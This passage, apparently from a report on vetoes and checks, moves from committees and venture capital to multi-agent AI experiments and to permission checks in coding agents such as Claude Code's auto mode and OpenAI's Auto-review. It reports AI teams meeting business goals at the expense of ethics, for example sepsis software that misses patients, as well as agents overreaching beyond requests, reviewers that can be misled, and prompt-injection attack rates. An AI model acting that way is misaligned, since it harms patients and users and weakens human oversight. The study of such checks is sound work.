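The groups were also less accurate than Condorcet's theorem predicts. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and err independently, their majority should be right about 97% of the time, but the groups were right 89.3% of the time. One likely reason is that the five students in a group all saw the same balls, so an unlucky series of draws misled everyone. Several models reading the same misleading document face much the same problem. However, *Are two heads better than one?*, the later published version, reports that groups did not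 simply follow their average, median or best player. Discussion seems to have added something, and experiments on teams of AI agents test whether models can benefit from it too.

### Mutual funds that need everyone's approval

Mutual funds, unlike laboratory groups, compete for customers. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used them for the first large test of the Sah and Stiglitz model. It covered 153,457 share purchases by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007. A single manager ran 324 of the funds. In 233, several managers decided together, and in the other 52, several managers could each buy independently.

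Funds have to publish their holdings every quarter, so Csaszar could see which shares each fund bought and which it passed over. A purchase counted as a missed error if the share did worse over the next quarter than the average of those the fund might have bought. A share the fund passed over counted as a false block if it did better than that average. Larger gains and losses counted for more. Csaszar then compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares, so that a fund would not look worse just for being in a difficult sector. A score of zero means that the fund's error equalled that of a random portfolio.

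| Who must approve | False blocks | Missed errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| A single manager | −0.17 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| All managers | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The errors follow the order the model predicts. Funds that needed everyone's approval bought fewer bad shares and missed more good ones than funds where any manager could buy. They also bought less, about 16 shares a quarter compared with 26. Single managers' errors fell in between, but did not differ significantly from those of funds that needed everyone's approval.

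Csaszar could not randomly assign structures to funds, and classed a fund as requiring unanimity if the analysts' report named several managers without explaining how they divided the work. But structure had no significant effect on errors in *selling* shares, which makes the explanation more convincing, because fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but sell semi-automatically.

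In total, no structure made significantly fewer errors than choosing shares at random. Committees prevented some bad investments but also blocked good ones. A missed gain of a dollar costs a fund as much as a loss of a dollar, so their caution earned them nothing, and they had the wages of extra managers to cover. Csaszar thinks it natural that most funds then chose the cheapest structure, a single manager. This result more or less fits the argument from competition.

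But the fund industry has since moved towards management by teams, which Patel and Sarkissian (2017) call an "overwhelming trend" in *To Group or Not to Group?* Earlier studies had found that teams brought no better returns. Patel and Sarkissian attribute this to database errors about who managed which fund, which hid up to half a percentage point of the benefit. Their teams need not decide unanimously, so the finding does not show that vetoes in particular help. The shift to teams does, though, make the popularity of single managers in Csaszar's sample look less like the settled result of competition.

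### Why some investors let one enthusiast decide

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, often let one partner approve an investment over the others' objections. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest US firms and got answers from 35. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% let a single partner go ahead unless somebody vetoed the deal. In practice vetoes were rare, and an enthusiastic partner was enough in 90% of the firms. At the next stage, only 20% formally used the single-partner rule, and fewer still did so for mature companies. Because the same firms changed their rules between stages, differences between bold and cautious firms don't explain the pattern.

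Malenko and colleagues explain this by how returns are distributed. Of the 8,603 financing rounds in their data, nearly half returned nothing. More than three quarters of seed investments returned nothing, but the best 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested, compared with 20 times for the best 1% of later investments. A firm that invests in start-ups makes most of its money from a few very large successes and can afford many failures.

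In their model, a company's value is the sum of many independent characteristics, such as its technology, market and managers, and each partner can judge only one of them. If the characteristics have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible, an enormous sum usually comes from one enormous component and many ordinary ones. One partner will see something extraordinary while the rest see a mediocre company, and a majority vote will reject it. If the distribution has thin tails, as a bell curve does, an outstanding company is usually good in many respects, and most partners will notice.

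An earlier version of *Catching outliers* gives an example with five partners, 20 characteristics and 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost or more is 55.7% if one partner can approve an investment, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. That version notes that treating the partners' information as independent exaggerates the difference. In the later version, the firms say they let one partner approve an investment to "catch outliers".

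The argument against vetoes is strong for an agent that looks for new drugs or business ideas. The best proposals may look bad to almost every part of the agent, and a failed idea does little harm if the agent only tests it.

An investor can lose only the money invested, while the gain has no fixed limit. Many of an agent's actions have the opposite pattern. The furniture maker gains at most a few thousand pounds from a cheaper haulier, but a leaked customer list or a contract that nobody can cancel could ruin it. If the *losses* are heavy-tailed, the same reasoning implies that a disastrous action will usually be terrible in one respect and ordinary in the others. If an action would leak the customer list, for example, the budget and off-switch parts would approve it and only the privacy part would object. A majority vote would let the disaster through, so a single objection should be enough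 to stop it.

Malenko and colleagues also find that letting one partner decide works badly if partners care too much about their own projects, because they then push through poor investments. Similarly, a privacy part that is penalised for every leak but never for a false block will veto far too much, so its builder would have to penalise both.

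## Experiments comparing single AI agents with teams that check each other

Most evidence on committees comes from people, who need wages and several minutes to consider a proposal. AI agents can check each other in seconds, and researchers can run the same models alone and in teams on identical tasks. Such experiments test the third premise, that checking loses more than it saves by preventing errors, more directly than studies of mutual funds do. But the members of nearly all these teams share one goal, and almost no team gives a member a veto, so the results apply more to ensembles and divided labour than to a purchasing agent whose privacy part can block a deal.

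### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 configurations, as one model was missing from two benchmarks. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the members debate until they agree. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some discussion between members. Every arrangement was allowed the same total amount of reasoning, so each team member could do less than the single agent.

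| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The largest gain came from centralised teams on financial analysis, where one agent could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The largest loss came from independent teams on planning. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages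 but no useful information.

These experiments mostly provide evidence about dividing up work, but their error figures come closer to measuring the value of checking. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. Centralised teams, which had central verification, therefore had almost none of the independent teams' extra failures. However, they did no better than single agents and took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

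### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression that relates performance to the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of a larger team in this regression is proportional to

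0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold's position is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a single agent's skill at a task from the effects of the task's other features. Planning in Minecraft, for example, is both fairly easy for a single agent and hard to divide. On office tasks, single agents were well above the threshold, but decentralised teams still did slightly better. However, the rule correctly predicted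 whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only capability, tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full version correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, which may be more useful to a developer than an accurate prediction of the score.

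The rule did badly in a later test on agents that talk to a user while they work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) covers about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

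Comparing single agents and teams on an equal budget is right for a customer who wants as much work as possible for a fixed sum. It is less suitable for a hospital, or for a furniture maker about to sign a contract that can't be cancelled, because either might gladly pay three times as much for fewer mistakes. The result without a spending limit is more relevant to them, and it does not support buying a team. Efficiency per agent can also mislead buyers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which is what customers pay for, kept rising as the team grew.

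The choice of token budget hardly matters for a filter. A privacy classifier that uses 2% of the tokens leaves the planner 98%, whereas three agents that split a budget equally get a third each. The poor average result for teams is therefore only weak evidence against giving a single agent a check that uses few tokens.

### Voting, debate and unanimity

Other experiments hold the team fixed and vary how it reaches a decision. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a majority vote without discussion 76.9%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of the benefit of these debates came from having several answers to count.

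Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose each of five agents has a belief equivalent to having seen three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. In the next round, each agent can expect to see three right answers and two wrong ones, counting its own. Adding these to its earlier votes makes six right out of ten, which is still 0.6. The actual answers may raise or lower its belief in the right answer, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

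The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers without judging the arguments for them. An agent that recognises a good argument could gain from debate, and when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professional roles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions. They also tried stopping agents from changing a correct answer once they had found it. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%, but it requires knowing which answers are correct. Programmers can sometimes check answers by running tests, but the furniture maker has no such test for a haulage contract.

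*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that automated searches for better team designs tend to rediscover a simple method, sampling and voting, under more complicated names. It also describes a position bias in models that choose between candidate answers. GPT-4o picked the first block of candidates in more than 45% of cases. A checking agent with this bias may approve a proposal because of where it appears in the prompt.

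Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, changed only the decision rule. Three agents with different expert roles discussed each question. Under the voting rules they chose between several answers at the end, and under the consensus rules they revised one answer until enough of them agreed. These are some of the scores for Llama 3 8B, with the single model reasoning step by step:

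| Task | Single model | Simple vote | Majority consensus | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| Multistep questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
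| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 55.2 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

On average, voting did 13.2 points better than consensus on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks. These averages leave out approval voting, which let agents approve as many answers as they liked and often led to no decision. Voting's advantage on reasoning tasks came almost entirely from reading comprehension and murder mysteries.

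The last two columns are the most relevant to vetoes. Unanimity and majority consensus never differed by more than 2.3 points, and neither was consistently better. Requiring everyone's agreement therefore made little difference to performance, probably because the agents agreed so easily. Teams under the consensus rules needed only 1.42 rounds on average. Under approval voting, 59% of discussions produced no decision, because agents often approved everything. An agent that agrees this easily is poorly suited to holding a veto. Blinder and Morgan's students gave in to their groups in much the same way.

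Stricter consensus did help on reading questions the text did not answer, where the right response was to decline. Of the tasks tested, this is the most similar to blocking a bad action, and the result fits the idea that unanimity is most useful when doing nothing is sometimes correct.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares a true veto rule, under which any module can reject a proposal, with a control rule that adds up weighted scores, so that a high score from one module can make up for a low score from another. This is almost exactly the contrast between a veto-structured agent and a unified maximizer. The paper uses the veto rule as a lower bound on how many proposals a system accepts. Counting acceptances can measure how cautious a veto is, but whether that caution is useful depends on how many of the rejected proposals were bad.

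### How compromise dilutes expertise

A team can also do worse than its best member because it compromises between that member's view and the others'. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using exercises that psychologists use on people. In one of them, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One of four agents received the experts' reasoning about every item. After discussion, the team's ranking had 78.7% more error than that agent's own. Telling the others who the expert was did not help, as the team's ranking then had 81.8% more error. Human teams usually match their expert in such exercises once they know who it is.

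Compromise may explain why teams did worse than their expert. In one transcript, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four.

On ordinary benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues report gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% between teams and a hypothetical selector that picks a correct member for every question whenever there is one. These gaps overstate the practical disadvantage of teams, because no such selector is available to a company. A company could instead use the best single model, which scored within two percentage points of the team on four of the five 100-question benchmarks. On the fifth, mathematics, the team scored 63% and the best model 73.5%.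 Adding weaker models to a good one therefore brought no gain over using it alone.

The same habit of compromise protected teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to push for the worst possible ranking, the team's result barely changed. A veto would alter both findings, because a saboteur could use it to block every decision, and an expert could use it to stop a bad ranking, though not to make the team adopt a good one. If the privacy part of the purchasing agent has a veto, it can stop the customer list from being sent, however many other parts want to compromise.

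### A million steps without an error

Checking had its most striking success on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which every step has one right answer. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed it using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that would have had practically no chance of doing so in a single run.

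Their system makes a fresh call to the model for each move and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If each call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the vote picks the right move with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.999, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly is effectively zero without voting, about 35% if *k* is 2, and about 99.9% if *k* is 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used. The expected number of calls per move is roughly *k*/(2*p* − 1), or about three when *k* is 3. The necessary *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would not need many more calls per move.

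Three matching answers in a row settle a move. If one answer differs, the system asks again, so a single dissenting answer is not a veto. At an error rate of one in a thousand, about 3,100 moves would have at least one wrong answer among the first three, and a strict veto would halt the puzzle at each of them.

The calculation also assumes that errors on the same move are independent. To make them more independent, the system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these often came from a confused run. Even so, one move took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues also put the full strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, and a short ordinary program could do the same.

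The third premise is clearly false for work of this kind, since paying about three times as much turns almost certain failure into success. The furniture maker may have some work like this, such as copying thousands of invoices into its accounts. Choosing a haulier is different, because three calls could return three different but sensible recommendations.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

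Dividing work among agents can weaken safety even when every agent uses a model that behaves well alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in 12 tasks, teams met business goals better than single agents but followed the models' ethical guidelines less well.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and remedies. In one task, a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of them, which would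 cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

Teams chose less safely than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 35 or 36 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other Claude models.

Each coder worked on its own module, and teams were less likely to run the complete system on real data. When they did find that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Whether anyone tested the system, noticed harm and attempted a fix accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The language model that labelled these behaviours from transcripts had to quote evidence, but it knew the outcome of each run, which could have biased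 it. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried something close to a veto, where a coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably work either.

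Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the complete system and able to change any file, worked better. Across models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agent's 24-point advantage. When the manager also wrote a safety specification before the work began, the gain rose to 32 points. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though teams using Opus 4.6 still scored eight points below a single agent.

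These results count against relying on many local approvals, each covering a small part of the job. They are less informative about a single veto over the finished product, because the safety lead could rewrite the software as well as object to it, and no version of the team had a lead who could only object. The purchasing agent's privacy part has a clear duty, like the lead, but it can only say no, like the reviewers. It would probably do better reviewing the whole contract than approving each clause separately.

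A hospital that compared only costs might still have preferred the unsafe team's software, because treating fewer patients saved money. The patients whose cases it missed would have borne much of the loss.

### Checking better models

If teams mainly make up for weak models, they should help less as models improve, and there is some evidence that they do. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team using an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single agent using a 32-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), adding a separate planner helped weaker models modestly, but the benefit shrank as models became more capable.

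Some teams can be replaced by a single agent with little loss of accuracy. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) rewrote three teams so that a single call to the model performed all the roles in turn. This used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long on average, while accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points. The programming test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so it shows little about whether that team's critic was useful.

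Li also identifies teams that cannot be merged in this way, including those whose members take independent samples, hold private information or have opposed aims. These features make a check hard to replace with a better planner, as with Chrome's critic, which never reads the web page. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly finds teams easiest to justify when their members differ in permissions, models or expertise. A better model may remove the need for a second agent acting as a "critic" long before it can replace a check that draws on separate information.

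A simple calculation shows how the quality of the checking affects the threshold. Let *a* be the share of tasks that a single agent gets right. A team repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The team does better if

*r*(1 − *a*) > *wa*, or equivalently *a* < *r*/(*r* + *w*).

If a team repairs 20% of wrong answers (*r*) and spoils 5% of right ones (*w*), it helps as long as the single agent is right less than 80% of the time. A threshold of 45% would mean that *w* is about 1.2 times *r*. Kim and colleagues' threshold may therefore reflect how poorly the teams they tested checked answers, as well as the teams' tight budgets. A check that rarely spoils right answers could still help when the single agent's accuracy is well above 45%.

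The safety gap between single agents and teams also does not shrink steadily as models become more capable. The most capable model had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. These gaps measure the harm from dividing work, not the benefit of checking a single agent, but they give little reason to expect more capable models to look after the whole system when no one is assigned to do so.

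The value of checking also depends on the length of the job. An agent that averages one error per thousand steps has about a 37% chance of finishing a thousand-step job without a mistake. An agent that is ten times more reliable has about the same chance on a job ten times as long. If people give better agents proportionally longer jobs, and a single mistake can ruin the result, checking each step will remain about as valuable.

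## Which checks developers and users have kept or removed

Builders and buyers can drop a check that is worth the delay it causes, because they notice the delay at once and may never learn of the mistake the check prevented. This bears on the fourth premise of the argument from competition, which is that they choose between designs by overall performance. Coding agents provide the best record of such choices, because users can turn off most of the checks with a setting and developers can count how many do.

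### From approving commands to interrupting the agent

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default gave users a veto by asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

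Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something looks wrong. This gives them less control than approving actions beforehand, since a user who is watching may not notice that the agent is deleting a database until it is gone. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reasons were that the user wanted to supply missing information or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

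The rise from 20% to 40% may not describe how a typical user changes. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

Anthropic reported that by August users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these users had approved tools such as Python, which can run almost any code.

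Careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they weren't agreeing to everything. A better test of carelessness is how often they approve dangerous commands.

### Testers who approved a dangerous command

To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run whatever the tester chose. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

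| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human veto to the automatic one would have gained very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

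The testers also became less careful as the prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

This experiment probably makes human approvers look worse than they are. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a destroyed database would not have harmed them. The comparison also leaves out false blocks, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. In March, after the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of real cases, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

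People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

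The two results aren't directly comparable, since a lounge pass is a matter of taste and a clearly dangerous command isn't. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. Prompts in coding agents are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not its effect on the user's files, so approving a routine-looking request can authorise a script whose contents the user never sees. The prompts may therefore explain some of the testers' failure.

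For another group in Yan's experiment, a model first screened the actions and either allowed them or referred them to the participant. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. If the model had vetoed every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the task required.

### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). Business customers could opt in at first. Anthropic scheduled the same change to most of its Claude apps for late October. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on other plans, although users and administrators can choose another mode.

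A default is mostly the seller's choice. Users who never open the settings used to have a manual veto and now have an internal check, without having chosen either. Any count of auto mode's users after August will include many of them, so it will overstate how many people prefer the classifier.

Anthropic reports that adopters of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Developers were not randomly assigned to auto mode, and those who write a lot of code or like to leave an agent running overnight have more reason to turn it on and would probably have shipped more anyway. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes. Anthropic attributes the increase to fewer interruptions. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, an agent with no checks would have that advantage too.

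Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison of harm has a similar weakness, because some people switch to manual approval for their most delicate work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Mistakes there do more damage, which would make manual sessions look worse even if manual approval worked well.

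All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has a commercial interest in longer sessions. A few months earlier, though, a rival had reached much the same conclusion about the problem with manual approval.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Users previously had to either approve each request to act outside the sandbox or give the agent full access. In April 2026 OpenAI added a third option, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A separate agent approves or denies each request, taking into account what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. The sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes, according to OpenAI's documentation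 page *Auto-review*.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

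The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users do. It still denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an overeager agent did something harmful. A check can be useful even if it approves almost everything, as long as most of the actions the agent proposes are harmless.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than full access, but it accounts for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff use in the Codex desktop app. This is some evidence that people will accept a small delay for a check, though staff at an AI company, with a security team to satisfy, are not typical customers. OpenAI's testers also found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

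Anthropic now uses the strength of its check as a selling point against OpenAI. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with attacks hidden in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without the checks, the attack success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

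If buyers care about such comparisons, competition can push developers to improve their checks. But the test also suggests that a check could lose its value if the model can resist attacks without it. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas Anthropic's classifier had almost nothing left to prevent because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack on their own. A customer worried only about this kind of attack would gain more from a better model than from a better veto.

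Competition can also make a check more lenient. In a post about an agent that reviews code, OpenAI argues that users bypass a defence that is slow or noisy, so it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer errors in exchange for fewer false alarms. This is sensible for a product that users can switch off, but it means that the checks most likely to remain in use are those that rarely flag a problem.

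### The actions people still want to guard

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but about 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Many developers evidently keep a veto they don't use carefully.

Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve actions without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems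 and approve more actions. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. The people who set these limits want something like the purchasing agent's privacy part.

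People are less strict in practice. A third group in Yan's experiment could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For access to private information, 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 to let it read private messages, 17 agreed. Overall, the share of unrequested activity this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action without standing rules.

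The participants in Yan's three groups nevertheless reported similar levels of control, which is a problem for the fourth premise. People notice an interruption, but they can't easily tell how many bad actions a check lets through, so they may choose the faster agent even when the slower one performs better overall. A buyer who can't run a study with a thousand testers has to rely on the seller's figures or on experience, and serious accidents are too rare for most users to learn much from experience.

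### Whether the vetoes were removed or replaced

In these products, developers have mostly replaced a slow veto outside the agent with a fast one inside it. Claude Code's new veto is stricter than the old one in one respect. Users could approve any action under manual approval, but the classifier in auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

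Some users have removed the veto. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists modes in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor Cursor that skip every approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 reports partly to problems with user review, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. These reports do not show how many sessions without approvals went well.

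Even in Claude Code's bypass mode, rules that forbid particular commands still apply, according to Anthropic's documentation. These vetoes use almost no resources, and a user who has written one presumably wants it.

Before August, the alternative to manual approval was often no approval, so a fast check may add a safeguard to many sessions rather than replace one. At Nuro, an Anthropic customer that develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer told Vorwerck he had started building an internal check as a substitute. It sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

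A quarter of sessions began in bypass mode before a fast check became the default. The best way to find out what those users object to would be to see whether that share shrinks. If they leave bypass mode, they probably objected to the waiting, but if most of them stay, they probably object to any check, however fast. Anthropic's August figures predate the change, so they don't show whether the share has shrunk.

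On present evidence, the fourth premise is partly true. Users dropped a check that slowed them down, but the main developers still sold agents with vetoes, because a fast check removed most of the delay and the developers had their own reasons to prevent accidents. The remaining checks are filters, so their success is only weak evidence about committees.

### Agents outside programming

Programmers may be unusually willing to let an agent run, since they can undo many of its mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, including banking, insurance and customer service. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in full or trial use.

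Of these deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data or write reports, and others could make changes that took effect only after passing rule-based checks.

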